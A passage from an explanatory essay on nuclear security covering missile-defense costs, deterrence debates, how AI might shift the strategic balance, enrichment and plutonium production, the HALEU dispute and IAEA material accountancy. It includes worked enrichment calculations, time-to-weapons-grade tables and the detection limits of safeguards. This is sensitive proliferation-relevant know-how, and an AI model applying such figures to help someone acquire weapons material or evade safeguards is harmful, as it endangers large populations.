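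That is 780 satellites per missile, a ratio close to the physicists' figure. Each satellite costs about as much as the missile, so the defender's disadvantage comes almost entirely from the number of satellites needed. Satellites at that height last only about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. The table includes only the initial set.

The Pentagon disputes the total, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts it at $185 billion over ten years. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes his complaint that outside analysts take the price of an older system and multiply it. He could be right, but the Pentagon also refused to brief the budget office on its plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The two figures cover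 different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein has also conceded that interceptors in space may be too expensive to build, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026).

Trump's order of January 2025 called for defense against all missile attacks, including those by Russia and China. In September 2026 Guetlein described the narrower priority of protecting the country's leaders from a surprise attack and the country itself from "rogue" states. A first stage, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing equipment. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee led by Trump's party cut the $17 billion request for the program, known as Golden Dome, in a draft bill.

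### The case for a limited defense

The narrower aim is easier to justify than the original one. If ten warheads each faced four independent interception attempts, each with a 55% chance of success, there would be a one-in-three chance of at least one warhead getting through. By Brodie's standard that's a poor defense. But on average only 0.4 warheads would arrive instead of ten. The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people, so anyone who thinks an attack is possible should want that reduction.

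Supporters also value missile defense for weakening nuclear threats, even if no attack follows. Peters (2025), in *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that America's adversaries want to limit its freedom of action. North Korea, for example, might hope that threatening Los Angeles would keep the United States from defending Seoul. Even an unreliable defense makes such a threat less certain to work.

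A bad cost-exchange ratio also need not be decisive when the defender is far richer than the attacker. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's. The $20 million price of a missile understates what another nuclear weapon costs North Korea, because each warhead also needs scarce fissile material. Controls on that material can help a limited defense by keeping the number of incoming warheads small, but they don't limit decoys, which don't need fissile material.

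This is a respectable argument for spending far more on defense than the attacker spends, so it doesn't support the idea that equal spending would be enough. How well the defense works depends on how crude the attack is. The Pentagon's testing office says the ground-based system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may have some ability against the simplest threats, but they don't expect it to be reliable against anything beyond those within 15 years.

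Missile defense can also lead other countries to build more weapons. Chinese planners have to consider that the United States might strike first and then use its interceptors against the few missiles left. They can't safely assume that the interceptors will work as badly as American critics believe. China has been building hundreds of new missile silos, and missile defense is plausibly one of several reasons. The budget office's design would include three ground-based sites with 60 interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. At nine interceptors per warhead, those 180 would be enough for 20 warheads. Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have, but they might build more anyway to make sure they keep that ability.

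### Shelters and border detectors

Shelters can save many people from fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after an explosion near the ground. Switzerland has shelter places for nearly its whole population. But shelters help much less close to the explosion, and people have to reach them in time. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, and some of that time would pass before anyone sounded an alarm. People who got underground in time would still lose their city. An attacker who wanted to kill them as well could aim more warheads at the same place, which is cheaper than digging deeper shelters for millions.

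Missile defense also does nothing against a bomb that arrives some other way. Russia has announced a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a long-range cruise missile partly to get around American defenses. A terrorist group would be more likely to use a truck or a ship. Radiation detectors at ports and border crossings make smuggling riskier, but they work only at short range, and highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation. More than ten million shipping containers reach American seaports each year. A bomb that reaches the dock is already in a city, so finding it there may be too late. Guards have a much better chance of preventing theft at the limited number of known buildings where the material is kept.

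### Deterrence as a substitute

Nuclear-armed states couldn't block an attack, so they have relied on making it suicidal. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, explain that this depends on a "second strike", the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. States protect their second strike by hiding weapons, moving them or putting them in hardened silos. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks.

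Deterrence is affordable because stopping a warhead costs more than adding one, which is also why defense is unaffordable. An aggressor who wants to escape retaliation has to stop almost every warhead that survives the first strike, so the aggressor faces the unfavorable cost-exchange ratio. The retaliating side doesn't need to match its enemy's arsenal, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads and can make the aggressor's victory meaningless if it escapes.

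Deterrence works only by influencing decisions, so it protects nobody once somebody has launched. It needs an opponent that has something to lose, controls its own weapons and expects the victim to know who attacked. Every new nuclear-armed state must also meet those requirements. Nine such states form 36 pairs, and twenty would form 190. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but leaders would have more rivals to watch and more false alarms to interpret. New arsenals also tend to be small and easy to destroy, which gives a neighbor a reason to attack early and the owner a reason to fire at the first warning.

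The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought such worries overblown. In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because anybody can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. He thought a few weapons that might survive an attack were enough to deter one, so even poor states could deter attackers, and a slow spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely. Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book they published together in 1995, replied that governments don't behave like a single careful person. He argued that military organizations follow routines, hide their mistakes and sometimes prefer to attack before a rival gets stronger. Sagan had already documented a series of dangerous accidents and false alarms in the American arsenal, which had more money and experience behind it than most new arsenals would.

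Events in South Asia support both Waltz and Sagan. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025. As Waltz would expect, neither conflict became nuclear or grew into a full-scale war. But Sagan pointed out that Pakistani officers had planned the Kargil operation partly because they thought the bomb would protect them from a large response.

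The wider record can't settle it either. Nuclear-armed states have gone about 500 country-years since Nagasaki without using a nuclear weapon in war. By a standard rule of thumb for events that have never happened, that record is compatible with any rate of use up to about 3 in 500, or 0.6% per country per year. At that upper limit, nine states would use a nuclear weapon about once every 19 years. At 0.01%, they would use one about once every 1,100 years.

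The number of nuclear-armed countries matters a lot if the true rate of use is in the middle of the range. At an illustrative rate of 0.1% per country per year, the chance of at least one use over 50 years would be 36% with nine such countries and 78% with thirty. This calculation treats the countries as independent and equally careful, which they are not. Waltz would also object that the rate might fall as more states acquired the means to retaliate. The evidence for that effect is thin, and relying on it puts cities at risk.

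Waltz's reasoning is weaker for attackers who can't be identified or have no territory to retaliate against. Radar can trace a missile to its launch site, but not a bomb that arrived in a shipping container. Laboratories can analyze the debris and compare it with known material, though this takes time and works best if they already have samples from the right source. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that a state which gave terrorists a bomb would probably be found out, since investigators had traced most of the deadliest past attacks and few states could have supplied the material. The risk of being found out gives a government good reason not to hand over a weapon deliberately, but it would not deter thieves, and the argument becomes less convincing as the number of possible suppliers grows.

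### Whether advanced AI could change the balance

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's account, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, while costs stayed the same for a rival without such AI. The leading country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, as well as the sensors and missiles to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack.

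In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while an attacking missile still costs $1 million. The tenfold drop that the essay forecasts would only make the two prices equal. Applied to the estimates above, that tenfold drop would cut the ratio for four ground-based shots from 14 to 1.4, which is close to passing Nitze's test if somebody also solved the decoy problem. AI might help with decoys, since telling warheads from balloons depends partly on interpreting sensor data. The ratio for the space-based layer would fall from about 860 to 86, so AI would have to change the design as well as the price.

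A tenfold drop in the cost of rockets seems possible, but only if AI transforms suppliers and factories as well as research and administration. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and administration, which AI could largely take over, make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so removing both entirely would make rockets two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to eliminate some 70 to 80% of the cost of building and flying them. Pimpale points out that this cost includes a lot of engineering work, as well as components such as star trackers (cameras that satellites use to orient themselves), which can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

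An attacker attempting a disarming strike needs near-perfect success, as Brodie's defender does. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is about 60%. If one survives with 200 warheads, a missile shield that stops 95% of them lets ten through. Pimpale is right that a shield makes a less thorough strike possible, but the strike and the shield both have to work almost perfectly on the same day, and nobody can rehearse the plan.

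Finding the submarines is the hardest part. Pimpale expects radar satellites to spot the faint wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface, lasers to reach as deep as 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow any submarines detected. Winter-Levy doubts that these methods would track submarines reliably. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Their owners can also use decoys, jam sensors, or keep the submarines in waters they control. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

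The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is a partial counterexample. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Navy was at times quite good at following them, since they were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. AI might create another such opportunity. Whether anybody could use it depends largely on how much time the other side has to respond, and forecasts like Stefanick's assume it has enough. Lalwani and Winter-Levy admit that a very rapid jump in AI capabilities could upset their conclusions. Even then, the leading country would have to launch thousands of satellites in full view of its rival, and its president would have to trust that an AI system had found every weapon.

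A country that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might act before it knew for certain. Pimpale lists three things it could do: build more weapons, seek a treaty, or sabotage the leading country's AI projects. Other strategists had already proposed threatening such sabotage to deter these projects. The country could also launch its missiles on the first warning of an attack. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path can cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, so the country's leaders would have less than ten minutes to work out whether the warning was real.

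## Why every bomb depends on material that is hard to make

Because there is no reliable way to stop a nuclear attack, it matters a great deal how many people can prepare one. After the Second World War, many Americans hoped secrecy would keep that number small, because they believed the key to the atomic bomb was a secret that a spy could carry abroad on a few pieces of paper. The Soviet Union did have spies in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first bombs, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. But Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes that even without the spies, the Soviet project would have succeeded within another year or two.

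### What three physicists could do with a library

France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had started to worry about an unspecified "Nth country". In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether such a country could design a working bomb from published literature alone.

The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has released the surviving records with heavy official redactions. Livermore gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and later added a third. They could use the laboratory's computers but no classified papers. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the committee's facial expressions might have given something away. The work took about three years instead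 of the expected one. After the physicists' last briefing, the weapons designer James Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

Plutonium was the main expense in the experiment's estimate of the imaginary country's costs. Making 50 kilograms would require a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build. Running them would take several hundred employees, 100 tons of uranium and about $10 million a year. An imaginary treasury ruled that the country could afford only one kind of fissile material.

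The Manhattan Project had spent its money in much the same way. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion up to the end of 1945. Hanford in Washington State, where it made plutonium, cost $390 million. Together they made up about 84% of the project's total cost of roughly $1.9 billion. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4%, while a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly seven times as much.

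Spending is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because physicists cost less than factories and the project built several kinds of plant at once when nobody knew which would work. A country that copied only the best method would have spent much less, but it would still have needed a factory.

### From material to a weapon

A country with enough plutonium doesn't yet have a bomb, and Frank thought the remaining work was harder than the experiment made it look. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Livermore had picked them for their ability to work independently. Frank also said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to pass on.

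Sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practicing a craft alongside others who already know it. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb-making depends on it so heavily that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting the skill die out. The Livermore physicists never had to machine plutonium or build anything. Their bomb was small enough for an airplane or a truck but too big for a missile, so a state that wanted to put one on a missile would have needed years more work. They also saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful kind that uses fusion, without testing it.

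All of this slows states down and may stop a terrorist group entirely, although Robert Selden, one of the three, later thought that a group could succeed if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. But a state can do the design work while its reactors or enrichment plants are still making the material. At Los Alamos, the designers of the uranium bomb had largely finished by early 1945 and then waited until July for enough uranium, though for the plutonium bomb the design and the material were ready at closer to the same time. Design work also needs few people and no very large buildings, so outsiders have little to see. Controls on material are useful mainly because factories are easier to watch than designers, and that would be true even if designing a bomb were harder than making the material.

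### Why no design can do without it

A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 2.5 neutrons on average when it splits, so more than 40% of those neutrons must split another nucleus for the chain reaction to grow. A neutron typically travels several centimeters through the metal before splitting a nucleus, which is why too many escape from a small piece. Halving the width of a ball leaves an eighth of the material but a quarter of the surface, so the smaller ball loses a larger share of its neutrons.

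Designers can reduce neutron losses by sending some neutrons back or by packing the nuclei closer together, and both ideas have been public for decades. They lower the amount of material needed, but a bomb still needs enough nuclei for the neutrons to hit.

The energy a fission bomb releases also sets a minimum for how much material it needs. Each fission releases nearly the same amount of energy, and splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release as much as 17,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released the equivalent of about 15,000 tons. A fission bomb that powerful therefore has to split at least three-quarters of a kilogram, and it has to contain more than that because real bombs split only part of their material. Thermonuclear weapons get much of their energy from fusion but need a fission explosion to start it. A bomb that used fusion alone would not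 be bound by this minimum, but nobody is known to have built one.

For its inspections, the IAEA uses a practical figure called the significant quantity, the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium.

### The work of enrichment

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and sends out two. The product contains a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste (the industry says "tails") contains a smaller share. The standard measure of the effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) sets out the formula:

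S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

- S is the separative work, in SWU.
- F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, in kilograms.
- f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- V(x) measures how lopsided a mixture is. It is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as either isotope comes to dominate.

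The work is therefore the total increase in lopsidedness between what enters the plant and what leaves it. In an ideal plant, this work is proportional to the amount of material flowing through the equipment, and so to the machinery and energy required. The plant loses no uranium, so F = P + W and F × f = P × p + W × w, which together give F = P × (p − w) / (f − w).

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so at 90% enrichment the product must weigh 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg. Natural uranium has f = 0.00711. If the waste is 0.3% uranium-235 (w = 0.003), the plant needs 27.8 × 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 6,060 kg, of feed, and all but 27.8 kg of that becomes waste. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives S = 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,400 SWU.

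The same formula shows how much of this work remains for someone who starts with partly enriched uranium. The last column is calculated for a plant just large enough to make one significant quantity a year from natural uranium.

| Starting material | Amount needed | Work still to do | Share already done | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 0% | 1 year |
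| 5% | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 71% | 15 weeks |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 130 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

Uranium enriched to 5% is much more than one-eighteenth of the way to 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5% there are 19, and at 20% only four. By the time the uranium reaches 5%, the plant has discarded more than nine-tenths of the metal it started with, so it has much less left to process.

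This is why a civilian enrichment industry shortens the path to a bomb even if everyone in it is honest. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the work needed to fuel one large reactor at about 140,000 SWU a year. In theory, a plant of that size could make a significant quantity in about two weeks from natural uranium, about four days from 5% reactor fuel, or less than a day from uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran has stockpiled. The operators would first have to rearrange the plant, and inspectors would probably notice, but the inspectors would have little time to raise the alarm.

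### Reactors and plutonium

A state that uses plutonium does not have to separate isotopes, because it can extract the plutonium from used reactor fuel chemically. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so the state may not need an enrichment plant.

A reactor that makes plutonium has to get rid of a lot of heat. As a rule of thumb, it makes about one gram of plutonium a day for every megawatt of heat it produces. A significant quantity, 8 kilograms, therefore takes 40 days in a reactor that produces 200 megawatts of heat and almost 11 months in one that produces 25. The heat has to go into a river, the sea or the air, where satellites can often detect it. Reprocessing is also conspicuous, because workers have to handle the used fuel by remote control behind thick walls, and cutting the fuel open releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that monitors can detect downwind.

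### What each route looks like from outside

Energy use gives a rough idea of how visible a plant is, since power lines and waste heat are hard to hide. The table uses the World Nuclear Association's electricity figures for enrichment and the rule of thumb for reactors.

| Route | Energy for one significant quantity | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor and reprocessing | About 190 million kWh of heat | Cooling equipment, warm water, krypton-85 |
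| Gaseous diffusion | About 13 million kWh of electricity | Huge buildings, heavy power supply, waste heat |
| Gas centrifuges | About 270,000 kWh of electricity | Fairly ordinary industrial buildings, purchases of special parts |
| Lasers | Developers expect low use | Not established for a full-size plant |

Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. Each barrier enriches the gas so little that making reactor fuel takes about 1,400 stages, each with pumps and cooling. Anyone with aerial photographs could find a plant with that much equipment. Diffusion also uses a lot of electricity. At the height of the Cold War, diffusion plants used an estimated 7% of American electricity, and a French plant that closed in 2012 used most of the output of four nuclear reactors.

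Centrifuges need 10 to 20 stages and about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion does. At that rate, a significant quantity takes as much electricity as 25 American homes use in a year. The plants can also be small, and the gas inside is mostly below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in rather than letting uranium out. No company uses diffusion today. The industry changed to centrifuges because they were much cheaper to run, and the change made enrichment much harder to detect.

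Centrifuge plants are still hard to build well. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report from the US Congress's auditors, cites an estimate that four companies hold more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity. Since 2013, the United States has had no plant that can enrich uranium for military use. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads, expects to spend about $36.8 billion on the problem through 2052. It doesn't expect a pilot plant to begin limited operations until 2035.

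Enriching enough uranium for one bomb is a much smaller task than meeting the American government's needs. The National Nuclear Security Administration wants 1.7 million separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, each year for naval fuel and for tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. This is more than 300 times the work needed to produce one significant quantity, which is roughly enough material for a bomb. American law and policy also rule out foreign enrichment technology for these purposes. India, Pakistan and Iran have all built small centrifuge plants, and the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp has argued that many other countries could build simple centrifuges without help.

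Lasers could make the problem worse. In the most developed process, a laser tuned to an exact frequency excites only the molecules that contain uranium-235. This separates far more in one pass than methods that rely on the small difference in weight. On November 30, 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, that NRC (2026) calls the first commercial one of its kind in the world. According to *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026), the license allows up to 6 million SWU a year, and production should start in 2030. That is enough enrichment work to produce about 1,100 significant quantities a year, although the plan is to recover uranium from old enrichment waste, which would not produce weapons material.

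In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the commission to assess the risk of proliferation before licensing laser enrichment plants, and the commission refused. If lasers do use less space and power than centrifuges, a secret plant would be harder to find. But the US government spent about $2 billion on an earlier laser process and abandoned it, and a laser plant that the commission licensed for North Carolina in 2012 was never built. The owners of the planned Paducah plant have not yet made a final decision to invest. If rich countries with open supply chains struggle this much, a secret program probably would too, at least until a working plant shows which approach is worth copying.

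### The dispute over HALEU

Many companies designing smaller or more advanced reactors plan to use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) instead of the usual fuel, which is enriched to 3 to 5%. The HALEU they plan to use is usually enriched to 19.75%, just under the official threshold for highly enriched uranium. Definitions of HALEU start at either 5% or 10%.

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the 20% enrichment line has little to do with physics. Based on a 1954 Los Alamos study, the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched below 10% was useless for weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. Later US security rules still exempted everything below 20%, for reasons that remain classified.

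The exemption mattered little while HALEU was mostly fuel for research reactors, which hold small amounts. Some of the new reactor designs need thousands of kilograms. Kemp and colleagues estimate that several hundred to 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% could produce an explosion at least as large as Hiroshima's, so one reactor might contain enough. They called for a new government study and suggested limiting power reactor fuel to 10 or 12% enrichment in the meantime. They want anything higher to be protected like weapons material. Current rules for HALEU aim to detect a theft early, while rules for the most dangerous materials aim to prevent one.

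The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body for nuclear scientists and engineers, replied in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anybody had tried to divert it. It argued that a material that can sustain a chain reaction isn't necessarily practical for a bomb, and that some advanced fuels might be impossible to use in one. It also said that the United States should not change an international threshold on its own, and that the article had prejudged the result of the study it called for.

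The 60-year record is weak evidence about power reactors, because it comes mostly from the small quantities that Kemp and colleagues had already excluded from their argument. The society has a better case against the article's warning that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", which could be true only of a country that had built and tested everything else in advance. Outsiders can't say much about whether a HALEU bomb is practical, because the best evidence is secret.

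The risk that HALEU will be enriched further can be assessed without secret evidence. Enriching uranium to 19.75% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade (90%). A ton of HALEU contains enough uranium-235 for nearly eight significant quantities at that grade, and finishing each would take a little over 500 SWU. That requires an enrichment plant, which most countries and all known terrorist groups lack. The fuel would also have to be turned back into gas, which is laborious when tiny grains of uranium are wrapped in layers of carbon or ceramic. HALEU is therefore most worrying in a state that already has centrifuges. Theft by a terrorist group is a serious danger only if Kemp and colleagues are right that HALEU can be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

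HALEU can also make the world safer when it replaces highly enriched uranium, which a thief could more easily use in a bomb. The NNSA has been converting research reactors in this way. The concern is about using HALEU in power reactors that would otherwise run on uranium enriched to 5%.

NNSA (2025) replied in *Science* that its laboratories had regularly evaluated the risks and that it was about to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Much of this work is classified, and no public version of the study appears to have come out. Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the original article, still said in 2025 that governments had not adequately considered the danger. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, estimates that planned reactors would need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tons of this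 uranium.

Production is going ahead in the meantime. The US Department of Energy has awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build HALEU capacity. One of them, Centrus, runs the only American plant that makes HALEU, a set of 16 centrifuges in Ohio. Centrus had signed its $900 million contract by July 2026 and will turn the plant into a commercial operation (Patel, *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*, 2026). In October it shipped the first new centrifuge for a larger expansion (World Nuclear News, *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion*, 2026). It should begin deliveries to Oklo, a reactor developer, in 2029 (World Nuclear News, *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment*, 2026). In Britain, the European company Urenco plans to make ten tons a year from the early 2030s. For now, only Russia and China can produce HALEU on a large scale.

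Nobody knows how much of this fuel the world will need. In 2021 an American industry group expected cumulative demand of 125 tons by 2025, yet by 2026 there was no commercial market in the United States. The Department of Energy expects to have about 21 tons available by the end of 2028. It has estimated that American demand could reach 50 tons a year by 2035 and 500 by 2050. At 1,000 kg per weapon, the top of the range in *Science*, 21 tons would make 21 weapons and 500 tons would make 500. Changing the permitted enrichment would be much cheaper before companies have built reactors around 19.75% than afterwards.

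### If bombs had needed no scarce material

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, a bomb needs only metal, glass and a battery, so no factory is required. Szilard, the inventor in this scenario, has to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and each explanation spreads the idea further. The real Szilard also urged colleagues to keep quiet about chain reactions. Secrecy failed within a few years in our world too, but a physicist who learned the secret still had no enriched uranium.

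A bomb made from glass and a battery is an extreme case because both the material and the design are easy. The Nth Country Experiment suggests a less extreme case, in which only the material is easy. If natural uranium worked as well as weapons-grade uranium, but designing and building the bomb were as hard as it really is, almost any government could have had a small arsenal within a few years of deciding to build one. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and in this case there might have been more.

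Individuals and small groups would still have found it difficult to build a bomb, and the degree of difficulty would have mattered a great deal. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, which is about 8,000 people today. If one in a thousand of them had the skill, there would be eight, and police might hope to catch most of them. If the bomb were as simple as Bostrom's, all 8,000 could build one. Bostrom adds that the more damage a single attack does, the harder the weapon can be to make and still threaten civilization. Even eight people who could each destroy a city may be too many.

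Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also looked for uranium. It had money and trained scientists, and in 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently in part to mine uranium there. Without an enrichment plant or a reactor, it could not have made a bomb from the ore.

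## How nuclear material is measured and watched

Under the standard agreement between the IAEA and countries without nuclear weapons, full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they would not have covered the ore that Aum Shinrikyo hoped to mine. Once uranium reaches that stage, the agency tries to track it through every plant, reactor and store until it is used up or can no longer practically be recovered.

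Under the agreement, the purpose of inspections is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means that a state takes material out of peaceful use without saying so. Inspectors can't stop a government from doing this. They can only make it likely that other governments will find out, and hope that the risk of discovery deters it. Guarding the material against thieves is the job of the country that holds it, not the inspectors.

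### What counts as significant and timely

The significant quantities of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU include an allowance for material lost in processing, so they are not critical masses. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets a higher figure of 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below 20% enrichment, because it would still need enriching.

How often inspectors need to check material depends on its conversion time, the glossary's term for how long a state would take to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb. The definition assumes the state has already built and tested everything else, and it excludes transport and final assembly. The agency's timeliness goals, which set the pace of inspections, roughly follow conversion time. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a safeguards textbook by Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), gives the goals in months.

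| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unused fuel and chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The first two goals are longer than the times they are meant to match. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds this puzzling, but has the more basic complaint that a week or a month would be far too short for diplomacy to work, even if inspectors noticed a loss on the first day. The agency's staff might not even have time to write their report for the board. On this view, no inspection schedule can make separated plutonium or HEU safe in a state that is ready to use it, and the only real remedy is for the state not to have any.

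Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium dates from the days of gaseous diffusion, when converting a plant to make weapons material was slow or impossible. They think a goal set today, with centrifuges in mind, would be much shorter. All these goals depend on inspectors having access. In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran, where war had interrupted inspections, that the goal for HEU was one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

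### Declarations and the material balance

The cycle starts soon after a state's agreement takes effect, when the state sends the IAEA a list of all the nuclear material it has to declare, along with the design of each nuclear plant. Inspectors visit each new plant to check that it matches the design, and they can keep checking until the plant has been dismantled or made unusable.

The state and the agency then divide each plant into areas that work like bank accounts. Operators record everything that enters or leaves an area, and the state reports the changes to Vienna within 30 days of the end of each month. About once a year the operators take stock of what is actually there. The comparison between the books and the stock is called material accountancy, and it comes down to one equation:

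Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 600 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for.

At most reactors, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, because fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. If an assembly is missing, someone has made a mistake or taken it. Plants that handle material as powder, liquid or gas have to weigh, sample and analyze it, and each step adds a small error. Some material also sticks to pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate the amount. As a result, these plants almost always have some material unaccounted for, and in some years they seem to have gained material.

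Inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects for each type of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. These are standard deviations, so the error will be smaller than the published figure about two-thirds of the time.

### The limits of accountancy at a large plant

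A large reprocessing plant can handle 800 tons of used fuel a year, of which about 1%, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. Even a 1% measurement error therefore gives the yearly balance a standard deviation of 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities.

The inspectors first have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they will accept a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, the statistics of the bell curve put the alarm at 1.65 standard deviations:

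1.65 × 80 = 132 kg

A loss of exactly 132 kg would set off this alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, the loss must be another 1.65 standard deviations above the alarm level:

132 + (1.65 × 80) = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If one significant quantity were missing, the alarm would have about a 6% chance of going off, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. On its own, the yearly balance is nearly useless for the purpose stated in the agreement.

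Changing the alarm level doesn't help much. The agency gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, and at that rate the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm every five years, it falls to about 199 kg, which is still 25 significant quantities. They have good reason to keep false alarms rare, since each one leads to a long investigation and the suspicion that a government has taken plutonium for a bomb. At a 5% false-alarm rate, twenty plants with no plutonium taken would produce about one false alarm a year.

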